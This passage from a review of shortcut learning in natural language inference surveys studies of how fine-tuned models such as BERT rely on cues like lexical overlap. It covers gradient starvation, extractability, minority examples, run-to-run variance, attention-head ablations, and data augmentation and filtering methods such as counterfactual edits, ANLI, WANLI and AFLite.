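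Scrambling a feature is an intervention, so this is causal evidence about what the trained networks used. But the simple feature had no exceptions, unlike most cues in language datasets, so the networks had almost nothing to gain from using the other features.

Gradient starvation may explain why a network that has learned an easy feature doesn't go on to learn a better one. The easy feature makes the network confident on most examples, which removes the gradient it needs to learn anything else. In the worked example, the exceptions preserve some of that gradient. With a perfect cue, the gradient falls from 0.5 to only 0.001 once the network is 99.9% confident. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) cites a theoretical account by Pezeshki and colleagues (2021) as one of many attempts to separate the influence of the data from that of the network's own biases. A related loss of gradient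 can occur inside attention when the softmax saturates, as a later section explains.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a trade-off between a short description of the model and a short description of the labels that the model leaves uncertain. A complex rule is worth learning only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than it lengthens the description of the model.

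In the worked example, the cue leaves a loss of 0.098, or 0.14 bits per example. Suppose the intended rule takes 10,000 more bits to describe than the cue (also an invented figure). After about 71,000 examples, the bits the rule saves on predictions make up for its longer description. As Gardner and colleagues point out, collecting more data in the same way leaves a cue just as predictive, but it also adds exceptions, so learning them saves more bits in total. A perfect cue would have no exceptions, so no amount of data would make up for the rule's longer description.

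Marty and colleagues argue that more data can also hurt, because it can make it worthwhile to learn complex cues that are unreliable elsewhere. On a partly artificial benchmark, they found that networks went through the predicted sequence of features. This supports the theory but doesn't establish how many examples a dataset like MNLI would need.

### Extractability and evidence

Simple features are harder to define in language. A probing classifier is a separate classifier trained to predict a feature from a network's vectors. Such classifiers can identify who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy, yet BERT often fails when a hypothesis swaps the subject and object.

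Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, propose that what matters is how easily the network can extract the right feature compared with the cue. They measure this with minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits needed to send someone a feature's labels if that person already has the inputs and learns to predict the labels along the way. A classifier learns an easy feature quickly, so few bits are needed. Their measure of relative extractability is

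MDL(cue) / MDL(target feature)

where a higher value means that the target feature is easier to extract relative to the cue.

They first trained a small recurrent network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The cue was always the presence of the number 2, which took about 400 bits to encode. The target feature varied from "the sequence contains a 1", which took about 300 bits, to "the first and last numbers are equal", which took about 398,000. They then replaced some of the training data with sequences that had the cue but not the target feature, which gave the network evidence against the cue. For the easy target, replacing 0.1% of the data eliminated the errors. For the hardest one, the network kept making errors even when a large share of the data contradicted the cue.

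Next, they fine-tuned pre-trained models to judge whether sentences were grammatical, using 20 pairings of a target feature with a cue. In one, the target was subject-verb agreement, and the cue was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both. Changing "wound" to "wounds" breaks the agreement but keeps the cue.

For each pairing, Lovering and colleagues found the smallest share of counterexamples that raised the model's F-score above 0.99. The rank correlation between that share and relative extractability was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, so the models needed fewer counterexamples when the target was easier to extract. When the target was easier to extract than the cue, models used the target even with no counterexamples in the training data. The training loss can't explain that choice, because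 both features fit those data equally well.

The researchers changed the number of counterexamples directly, so its effect is causal. They only measured extractability, using features that already differed in other ways, and they say they haven't shown it to be a cause. The sentences came from templates, and each dataset had a single cue. On the project page, the correlation between relative extractability and average F-score is also strong for BERT (0.79) and RoBERTa (0.83), but it is only 0.14 for a recurrent network with older word vectors, which could learn only 11 of the 20 targets even without a competing cue.

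If extractability matters, pre-training should be able to change which feature a model uses. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that RoBERTa can learn to favour linguistic features over surface ones, but only after a great deal of pre-training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends Lovering and colleagues' finding to reinforcement learning.

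### The few examples that contradict the cue

Real datasets contain some counterexamples, which Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) call minority examples. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, they found 727 non-entailed pairs in MNLI's training data whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The original HANS paper counted 261 exceptions to lexical overlap, presumably under a stricter definition. In QQP, Tu and colleagues found 247 non-paraphrase pairs with identical words.

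To test whether models learn from these pairs, Tu and colleagues deleted non-entailed MNLI pairs in descending order of word overlap and fine-tuned encoders on the rest. Accuracy on HANS fell as they deleted more, but deleting equal numbers of random pairs had no such effect. With 6.4% deleted, most of the pre-trained encoders scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. By then, they had deleted far more than the 727 pairs, so pairs with partial overlap must have mattered too.

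Their experiment on QQP isolates a much smaller group. BERT scored 36.1% on PAWS after training on QQP alone, and 45.9% after training on QQP together with MNLI, SNLI and HANS. Deleting 228 minority pairs from QQP lowered the second score to 38.2%, while deleting 228 random pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. The minority pairs make up less than 0.1% of QQP's training examples, and accuracy on QQP itself stayed at 91.3%. This is strong causal evidence that minority examples matter, although even 45.9% is below what a model would score by always answering "not a paraphrase".

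Pre-training helps models make use of the minority examples. In the same study, a version of BERT without pre-training scored 49.9% on HANS. With pre-training, the smaller BERT scored 62.5%, the larger BERT 71.4% and the larger RoBERTa 77.1%. The gains depended on what the minority examples covered. About 85% of the 727 pairs resemble HANS's lexical overlap items, and that was also where BERT did best:

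| HANS category | BERT's accuracy, entailed and non-entailed pairs together (%) |
|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 75.8 |
| Constituent | 59.1 |
| Subsequence | 52.7 |

The models also needed more time to learn the exceptions. BERT's MNLI accuracy levelled off after about three epochs (passes through the training data), but its HANS accuracy kept rising until about the tenth. The training loss on the minority examples took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. The worked example gives a reason to expect this: little gradient remains once a model has learned the cue. A researcher who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned much from the exceptions.

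How many exceptions a model needs also depends on how hard they are. When Tu and colleagues fine-tuned encoders directly on about 12,000 examples from each challenge set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100%, while accuracy on PAWS rose slowly to around 90%. PAWS sentences are about twice as long as HANS sentences and have more complex grammar. HANS is also unusually easy to learn from because all its sentences come from 30 templates.

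A later section covers attempts to give minority examples more influence. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports that further fine-tuning BERT on such examples made it more robust but slightly lowered its MNLI accuracy.

### One hundred runs of BERT

The training data may also not determine which of several solutions a model learns, which researchers call underspecification. To see how much this matters, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every run started from the same pre-trained parameters and used the same examples for three epochs. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting values of the output layer.

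On MNLI's development set, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. On HANS, the runs were far apart, as these scores on non-entailed pairs show (accuracy in percent):

| Non-entailed HANS pairs | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap, all types | 5 | 55 | 28 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 |
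| – prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 |
| – relative clause | 9 | 67 | 33 |
| – conjunction | 12 | 72 | 45 |
| – passive | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Subsequence | 1 | 14 | 5 |
| Constituent | 3 | 24 | 13 |

BERT's score of zero on subject–object swaps in the original HANS paper was therefore at the bottom of a wide range. Someone who tested a different run might have concluded that BERT got two thirds of the swaps right.

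Because nothing else varied, the random choices must have caused the differences. McCoy and colleagues suggest that training has many local minima (solutions that no small change to the parameters would improve) and is about equally likely to end at any of them. They don't test this conjecture.

Chance can't be the whole explanation, however, because no run got more than 4% of the passives right and all 100 did badly on the subsequence items. MNLI may contain enough exceptions of some types for a lucky run to learn from, but too few of others. That would fit Tu and colleagues' finding that most of the exceptions resemble the lexical overlap items, which is also the category that varied most between runs. None of these studies checked whether the number of exceptions of each type predicts how much the results vary between runs.

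### Separate basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for the local minima in the same 100 models. They mixed the parameters of two models, A and B,

θ = αA + (1 − α)B

and measured the MNLI loss as α went from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models are in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. If the loss rises in between, a barrier separates them.

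The models fell into two clusters. The larger averaged 30.1% on HANS's non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, while the smaller, with 12 models, averaged 9.6%. On MNLI, the larger cluster averaged 84.4% and the smaller 83.9%. Juneja and colleagues think that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence more or less as a bag of words, while those in the larger one use some grammar. But models in the larger cluster tended to do worse on the non-entailed constituent pairs, perhaps because a model has to recognise a clause before it can wrongly assume that the premise entails it.

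Cluster membership seems to account for only about 30% of the variance between runs in scores on the overlap pairs, an estimate based on the published averages and standard deviations. Within the larger cluster alone, these scores had a standard deviation of 11 points.

This evidence is mainly correlational, and the clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy. For MNLI, Juneja and colleagues argue that the difference on HANS is too large to be explained by ordinary accuracy. Their case is weaker for 100 models trained on QQP. The two clusters' average F1 scores were 87.9 and 87.2 on QQP and 43.6 and 42.4 on PAWS, and the gap was larger on QQP relative to the spread between models. The researchers acknowledge that PAWS may not capture what separates those clusters.

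Two further results limit the basin explanation. RoBERTa models didn't form clear clusters, although the barriers between them were of similar height. When Juneja and colleagues fitted BERT's output layer before adjusting the rest of the network, most of the clustering disappeared, but the HANS scores shifted only slightly. If the basins determined how well a model did on HANS, the scores should have shifted more.

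### The heuristic core

A Transformer layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. In *The Heuristic Core*, Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024) removed heads from a BERT model fine-tuned on MNLI to find out which ones it needed. They removed each head by replacing its output with the average of that output, and searched for smaller networks whose predictions stayed close to the full model's.

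The search was repeated with 12 random seeds. With half the components removed, the smaller networks stayed within about three points of the full model on MNLI, but their accuracy on one type of HANS item ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. With 70% removed, they still scored 74% to 76% on MNLI but failed almost completely on the non-entailed HANS items. A single trained model thus contains several smaller networks that perform similarly on MNLI but very differently on HANS.

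Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence against the explanation that a network learns separate solutions and training eventually picks one. If that were so, the smaller networks within the model that handle HANS should use different heads from those that fail, and the model should need fewer components once it has settled on a good solution. Instead, nine heads appeared in every smaller network they found, including the ones that failed on HANS, and the number of components needed to match the full model on HANS rose as the model improved. The same nine heads were already present just before the full model began to do well.

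Bhaskar and colleagues call these nine heads the heuristic core. Four of them mainly link words that occur in both sentences, which is the information the lexical overlap heuristic uses. If these heads only supported the heuristic, removing them should help on HANS. Instead, the scores on most non-entailed pairs fell (accuracy in percent):

| Heads removed | MNLI | Subject–object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause after a verb such as "believed" |
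|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.4 |
| One outside the core (average) | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 23.0 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 12.7 |
| These three core heads together | 80.4 | 3.6 | 11.1 | 4.7 |

The model seems to learn which words the sentences share and later adds heads that use this information to work out how the words relate. Not every head in the core helped with this. Removing one in layer 10 raised accuracy on some constituent items but also lowered the MNLI score by 1.8 points.

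The results on QQP were similar. Eight heads appeared in all the smaller networks, and five of them were also in the MNLI core. Removing head 0 of layer 4 reduced accuracy on PAWS non-paraphrases from 14.8% to 3.3%. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have heads for finding repeated words before fine-tuning. That would make overlap an especially easy feature to extract, as Lovering and colleagues' account requires.

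Removing heads is a causal test of what a trained model depends on, but it doesn't explain why training produces the core first. The researchers leave that question open. They found similar patterns in RoBERTa and GPT-2 but warn that models with seven billion parameters or more may learn differently.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

If underspecification were the main problem, some runs should find the intended rule by luck, even without counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues deleted counterexamples, most encoders dropped to about 50% on HANS, which is evidence against this. But they averaged only five runs per model, and an average can hide an occasional success. Lovering and colleagues' models learned some rules without counterexamples, but only when the rule was easy to extract. Making a grammatical feature easier to extract before fine-tuning, while leaving the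 MNLI data unchanged, would test their explanation more directly.

The explanations also differ on whether longer training should help. A poor run should improve with more epochs if models are slow to learn from the exceptions, but it may not if it is stuck in a basin. Juneja and colleagues followed models during fine-tuning on QQP and found that those near the boundary between clusters sometimes moved to the better one, while those near the centre of a cluster moved further in. But they trained for only three epochs, and Tu and colleagues saw HANS scores rise until about the tenth. Training the 12 MNLI models in the weaker cluster for longer would help to settle this, but neither team reports doing so.

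Someone training a model can either repeat the same training many times and keep the best run, or change the data or the method. Picking whichever of McCoy and colleagues' 100 runs did best on a challenge set would raise accuracy from an average of 19% to 66% on subject–object swaps, but only from 1% to 4% on passives.

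## Have richer datasets helped?

Researchers have tried changing the training data in several ways. Some added examples in which a known cue gives the wrong answer. Others had people edit existing examples until the label changed, or collected examples that current models get wrong. All three methods raise scores on test data that resembles the new examples. The gains on other data are usually smaller, and sometimes no larger than those from adding the same number of ordinary examples.

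### Adding examples that break a cue

In the paper that introduced HANS, McCoy and colleagues retrained their four models on MNLI plus 30,000 new sentence pairs, about 8% of MNLI's size. The new pairs came from the same 30 templates as HANS but didn't repeat any of its sentences. BERT then got all of HANS right, ESIM got almost all of it right, and SPINN scored at least 90% in every category. Decomposable attention, which ignores word order, still got only 26% of the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs right.

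The extra pairs raised MNLI accuracy by 0.3 points for BERT and ESIM, but lowered it from 67.0% to 63.9% for SPINN and from 72.4% to 66.0% for decomposable attention.

A perfect score on HANS means little when the training data contains the same templates, because a model could simply memorise which label goes with each one. To check for this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments. Each time, they left six templates out of the training data and tested the model on those six, so that every template was left out once. These are some of BERT's results (accuracy in percent):

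| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | Trained on MNLI | Trained on MNLI and other HANS templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0 | 100 |
| The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | No | 1 | 93 |
| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | No | 8 | 84 |
| The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | No | 39 | 8 |
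| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0 | 0 |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100 | 0 |
| The actor and the professor shouted. | The professor shouted. | Yes | 98 | 38 |

The new examples removed one cue but created another. When the training data included the non-entailed passive template but not the entailed one, BERT could learn that a passive premise means "not entailed".

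BERT's average accuracy rose from 12% to 56% on the 15 non-entailed templates but fell from about 97% to 73% on the 15 entailed ones. Its overall accuracy on unfamiliar templates rose from about 55% to 64%, far short of the 100% it reached when it trained on every template.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on another team's set of comparisons, where it had to judge, for example, whether "the cat is more nasty than the dog" entails the reverse. HANS contains no comparisons. The HANS-like training data raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. McCoy and colleagues think the difference arose because most HANS sentences are short.

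#### A few hundred examples of one construction

If McCoy and colleagues are right that BERT has the grammatical information but MNLI doesn't make the model use it, training on a few examples of one construction should also help with others. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) tested this prediction in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*.

Their most successful method, inversion, swaps the subject and object of a sentence from MNLI. "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" becomes "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and the two sentences form a non-entailed pair. The table gives BERT's average accuracy (%) after training on MNLI with different numbers of these pairs.

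| Test items | No added pairs | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–object swaps | 19 | 53 | 100 | 100 |
| Other non-entailed lexical overlap | 30 | 44 | 64 | 66 |
| Entailed lexical overlap | 96 | 93 | 77 | 77 |
| Non-entailed subsequence | 5 | 9 | 25 | 23 |
| Non-entailed constituent | 13 | 17 | 23 | 18 |
| All of HANS | 57 | 60 | 63 | 62 |
| MNLI | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 |

With 405 added training pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI's size, BERT got every subject–object swap right. With 1,215 pairs, accuracy also improved on constructions that weren't in the new data, rising from 33% to 83% on non-entailed items with relative clauses and from 41% to 89% on those with prepositional phrases. This supports the idea that BERT already had much of the grammatical information.

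But BERT also became more likely to answer "not entailed" when two sentences shared all their words, and its accuracy on the entailed overlap pairs fell by 19 points. Accuracy on the lexical overlap items, with entailed and non-entailed pairs weighted equally, rose from 62% to 75%. This is a substantial gain, but much smaller than the rise from 28% to 73% on the non-entailed pairs alone.

Passivisation, which turns "X contains Y" into "Y is contained by X", hardly helped. Adding 1,215 such pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed overlap items from 28% to 31%. Min and colleagues suggest that BERT may have learned to attend to word order only when a sentence contained an obvious marker of the passive, such as "by". Even on HANS's own non-entailed passives, inversion did better (13%) than passivisation (1%).

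The choice of premise also affected the results. BERT scored 44% on the non-entailed overlap items when the researchers paired each inverted sentence with the original MNLI premise, and 73% when they paired it with the same sentence before inversion. The second method guarantees that the two sentences share nearly all their words, so it probably gives clearer evidence against the overlap heuristic.

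The pairs didn't have to be very clean. Some inverted sentences were odd, and some had the wrong label. For example, if the buyer met the seller, the seller presumably met the buyer. MNLI accuracy didn't fall. However, shuffling the words of both sentences and assigning a random label gave no reliable improvement, so the added examples had to contain some information about grammar.

#### When the new examples are too narrow

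*Diversify Your Datasets* (Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues, 2019) tested how far such training carries over within a single skill. One test uses sentence pairs that require comparing numbers. For example, a marriage that lasted more than 7 years also lasted more than 2, but it may or may not have lasted 8. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI got only 39.8% of these pairs right.

After further fine-tuning on about 10,000 number pairs, BERT did well on new sentences of the same kind, but its MNLI accuracy eventually fell by up to 6.5 points. Rozen and colleagues then trained it only on numbers from 30 to 49. Its accuracy on numbers from 60 to 79 or 200 to 299 stayed below 70%, even after 20,000 training examples. They suspect it had mostly memorised which numbers are larger than which, without learning a rule that applies to new ones.

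Their other test involved pairs such as "lend Italy some of their land" and "lend some of their land to Italy". Adding 4,000 examples raised accuracy on contradictions from about zero to 90%, and BERT coped well with verbs that hadn't appeared in the new data. It did less well on complicated sentences after training on simple ones. The new examples therefore need different kinds of variety for different skills, and a test set built from the same templates won't show which kinds are missing.

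Adding an explanation to each example might convey the rule more directly. In *Investigating the Effect of Natural Language Explanations on Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhou and Tan (2021) wrote explanations for HANS's templates, such as "the psychologist by the programmers is still the psychologist". They trained one BERT-based model to generate explanations and another to predict the label from the sentences and the generated explanation. They used up to 16 training examples per template and took some test items from templates the models hadn't seen.

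The generated explanations reduced accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar items. Correct explanations greatly improved accuracy, so the problem was the generator. On unfamiliar vocabulary, 99% of its explanations mentioned people or places that weren't in the sentences.

#### Examples written by a language model

A large language model can easily write new examples, but the examples also need reliable labels. Stacey and Rei (2023), in *Distilling Robustness into Natural Language Inference Models with Domain-Targeted Augmentation*, wanted models trained on SNLI to do better on MNLI. They prompted GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write sentences that might appear in sources like MNLI's, such as a popular magazine article, and then to write a hypothesis for each label. This produced 47,955 pairs aimed at four of MNLI's genres.

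The new pairs lowered accuracy when used as ordinary training data. TinyBERT, a much smaller version of BERT, scored 54.2% on MNLI's matched genres after training on SNLI alone, but 45.6% after training on SNLI and the new pairs. GPT-3 had often written hypotheses that didn't fit the labels it was given.

Stacey and Rei got better results by discarding GPT-3's labels and using distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to each label. TinyBERT reached 55.8% accuracy when distilled from BERT on SNLI alone, and 57.2% when the GPT-3 pairs were added. On MNLI's mismatched genres, which the new pairs didn't target, the pairs raised accuracy from 57.7% to 59.9%. When the student was ordinary BERT, the pairs added only about 0.4 points on either set.

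Researchers also tried to weaken the overlap heuristic. They had GPT-3 write sentences and then build a second sentence from the shuffled words of each, which gave 4,695 new pairs. A small version of RoBERTa trained on MNLI scored 61.8% on HANS with ordinary distillation and 65.1% with the new pairs. The second model also had several teachers instead of one, so the pairs may not account for the whole gain. Giving more weight to hard examples already in MNLI, again with several teachers but without new data, gave a score of 65.9%.

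### Editing examples until the label changes

Someone has to know about a cue before they can add counterexamples to it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried to avoid this requirement in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They had crowd workers make small edits to training examples that changed their labels, like the edits used in contrast sets. The resulting data is called counterfactually augmented. Text the workers left unchanged appears with both labels, so a model has less reason to rely on any cue in it, even one nobody has noticed.

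For NLI, the workers started from about 1,700 SNLI pairs. They rewrote each hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels, and then did the same for the premise. With the premise "Students are inside of a lecture hall", for example, one worker changed "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field". Other workers checked the labels. The resulting training set has about 8,300 pairs, of which 6,664 are edited.

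The workers changed the premise but kept the hypothesis, so each original hypothesis appears with all three labels. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the 8,300 pairs scored 44.0% on SNLI, compared with 60.2% for one trained on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. The edits therefore weakened the cues in the hypothesis but did not eliminate them.

Kaushik and colleagues then trained BERT, which sees both sentences (accuracy in percent):

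| Training data | SNLI | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 1,670 ordinary and 6,660 edited pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on the edited data helped most on edited premises, where it beat training on the full SNLI set. On edited hypotheses, the full SNLI set was better. The test edits came from the same process as the training edits, so these results don't show how well the method works on other data.

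Kaushik and colleagues tested this for sentiment analysis. They compared models trained on 3,400 film reviews, half of them edited, with models trained on 3,400 ordinary ones. With the edited reviews, BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews. Across five types of model and three test sets, training on the edited data gave higher accuracy in 14 of the 15 comparisons.

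#### The null result for NLI

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, ran the missing out-of-domain test for NLI. They trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 pairs collected by Kaushik and colleagues, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, or on only the 1,700 pairs that the workers had started from, and tested all the models on MNLI.

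Training on the edited data worked no better than training on the same amount of ordinary data. It did work better than training on the 1,700 starting pairs, so the edits were useful, but the edited set was also larger, and any extra data would have brought the same improvement.

A minimal edit also repeats most of an existing sentence. Huang and colleagues counted the distinct four-word sequences in each training set. The edited set had 42,500 and the ordinary set of the same size had 60,200, so the edited examples added less new language.

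One test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MNLI, which introduces a negation without changing the meaning. On this test, models trained on the edited data did worse than models trained on either of the other sets. Huang and colleagues suspect that workers had often used negation to turn a pair into a contradiction, which would have strengthened negation as a cue for contradiction. On HANS, all the models scored below 3%, too low for a useful comparison.

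Editing existing examples has no clear price advantage over writing new ones either. Kaushik and colleagues' workers took about four minutes to revise each sentence. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one. They also cite a study of yes/no reading questions, which found that edited examples were worth collecting only if they were much cheaper than new ones.

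#### Why edits can hide useful features

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) attributes the mixed results to what the edits leave unchanged. For example, given a premise about two children eating a pizza, a worker might change the hypothesis from "The two children near the lady are eating something" to "The two children near the lady are drinking something". The verb separates the two labels, but "two" appears with both, so this pair doesn't teach a model to use the number. The number could still matter for another hypothesis, such as one that is false because it mentions three children.

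They formalise this with a linear model. Let the label y be 1 or −1, and suppose that some feature of the text has an average value of yμ, so that it points towards the right label. Now add an edited copy of every example in which the label is reversed but this feature stays the same. For the label 1, the feature's average is μ in the original examples and −μ in the edited ones. Over both,

½ μ + ½ (−μ) = 0

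The same holds for the label −1, so the feature no longer predicts anything. This is the intended result if the feature is a cue, but the calculation is the same for a meaningful feature that the workers didn't edit. Joshi and He prove that if the edited features carry too little of the relevant information, the model can end up further from the ideal one than if it had never seen the edits.

To test this on real data, they sorted the edits to SNLI by type. "Lexical" edits replace single words, "insert" edits only add words, and "resemantic" edits replace short phrases. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edited versions of one type, or on 1,400 ordinary pairs, and tested it on every type (accuracy in percent):

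| Training data | Lexical | Insert | Resemantic | Quantifier | Negation | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Lexical edits | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insert edits | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Resemantic edits | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on lexical edits raised accuracy on lexical edits by 4.5 points but lowered it on every other type, by 4.7 points on average. Training on insert edits had a similar effect, except that it also helped with deletions. Training on resemantic edits, the broadest category, worked about as well overall as training on ordinary pairs. When Joshi and He kept the amount of data fixed but mixed in more types of edit, accuracy on MNLI rose, as expected under their explanation.

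The results were better on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages. Training on lexical edits improved accuracy on all four other edit types tested, by between 2 and 12 points. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples belonged to the edited set, so the model could still learn the features that the edits didn't change from many ordinary questions. Joshi and He don't test whether this explains the difference, but it suggests that mixing edits into a larger dataset may work better than building one mainly from edits.

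The same reasoning may explain why edits worked better for sentiment. An opinion depends largely on evaluative words, many of which appear in reviews of films, restaurants and magazines alike, so workers who reverse the verdict of a film review will often change words that also matter in other kinds of reviews. A hypothesis can be false in many more ways, and edits rarely cover them all.

If narrow edits are the problem, looser ones might help. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite reviews to express the opposite sentiment, allowing larger changes than a minimal edit. Training on these rewrites improved sentiment classification on both familiar and new kinds of text, and in some settings it worked better than training on human edits. This agrees with Joshi and He's emphasis on variety, but it doesn't show that looser edits would improve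 on the null result for NLI.

### Collecting examples that models get wrong

Adversarial data collection uses a trained model to identify hard examples. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a passage and a target label and asked for a hypothesis that a model would misclassify. Workers saw the model's answer immediately and could try again if the model was right. Other people then checked the hypotheses it had misclassified.

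They repeated this over three rounds. The first round used the larger BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI. The next two used a group of RoBERTa models also trained on the examples from earlier rounds. The resulting dataset, ANLI, has about 163,000 training examples. The table gives RoBERTa's accuracy on each round's test set with and without ANLI in its training data. For the last column, the training data also included NLI pairs adapted from a fact-checking dataset.

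| Round | Training examples in ANLI | Trained on SNLI and MNLI (%) | Trained with ANLI as well (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,946 | 47.6 | 73.8 |
| 2 | 45,460 | 25.4 | 48.9 |
| 3 | 100,459 | 22.1 | 44.4 |

The scores of 25.4% and 22.1% are below chance because the test sets contain only examples that had fooled a similar model. As Huang and colleagues point out, this makes ANLI adversarial to the model used to collect it, so these scores are weak evidence of how often RoBERTa would fail on ordinary text. The improvements in the last column are also in-distribution results.

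Reading comprehension provides better evidence on whether the benefits of training carry over to other data. For *Beat the AI* (2020), Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues collected 36,000 SQuAD-style questions from workers trying to fool BiDAF, BERT or RoBERTa. These questions make up AdversarialQA, one of the datasets mentioned earlier as tests of reliance on cues. Training on them carried over well to questions that people had written without a model, but less well when the workers had been trying to fool a stronger model.

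Questions written to fool a weak model could still help train a stronger one. After training on questions written to fool the weaker BiDAF, RoBERTa reached an F1 of 39.9 on questions it couldn't answer when trained on SQuAD. Training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself gave an F1 of 41.0.

These comparisons don't show whether the questions were useful because they fooled a model, since different datasets usually come from different workers and passages. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested this by randomly assigning workers to write questions with or without a model to fool. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets, but worse on a varied collection of out-of-domain ones.

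Because the assignment was random, this is the strongest evidence on the method, and it is mostly unfavourable. A likely reason is that people trying to fool one model keep returning to whatever works against it, and so write questions that are hard but not representative of what other people ask.

### Generating and filtering

To build *WANLI* (Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), the researchers found groups of MNLI examples that shared a pattern difficult for a trained model. They showed each group to GPT-3 and had it write more examples of the same kind. An automatic filter removed the less promising ones, then crowd workers labelled the rest and revised some of them. The resulting dataset has 107,885 examples, about a quarter as many as MNLI.

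RoBERTa scored higher on all eight out-of-domain test sets when trained on WANLI rather than MNLI, with gains of 11 points on HANS and 9 on ANLI. This result is stronger than most of those above because WANLI is smaller than MNLI and other researchers had built the tests for different purposes. By contrast, Stacey and Rei found a drop when they used GPT-3's own labels. Human labelling is a plausible reason for the difference, although the studies also differ in other ways.

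Removing easy examples can also make a dataset harder. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) does this with an algorithm called AFLite. The algorithm represents each example as a vector computed by a pre-trained model, then trains many linear classifiers on random parts of the data and tests each on the rest. It removes the examples that most of the classifiers label correctly, because those labels are easy to predict from the vectors. It repeats this until few easy examples remain.

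Filtering SNLI in this way lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people continued to do well. The drop alone doesn't show that RoBERTa had relied on cues, because any filter that removes examples that are easy for models will lower their scores. Models trained on the filtered data did better on HANS than models trained on all of SNLI, which is better evidence. AFLite doesn't need a list of known cues, but it can't distinguish a cue from a meaningful feature that is easy to extract, so it may also discard examples that a model solves in the intended way.

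### Can a dataset be fully balanced?

Filtering and editing both move a dataset towards balance, where no feature predicts the label on its own. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* that complete balance is neither attainable nor desirable.

A dataset might contain four equally common reviews: "good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each of the words "good", "bad" and "not" appears equally often with both labels, so no single word predicts the label. But the combination "not good" does, and a model could memorise it without learning how negation works in general. Preventing this would require balancing pairs of words as well, then triples, and so on. Balancing every combination, however, would remove the task itself, because a model could not learn the sentiment of "not good" if it appeared equally often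 in positive and negative reviews.

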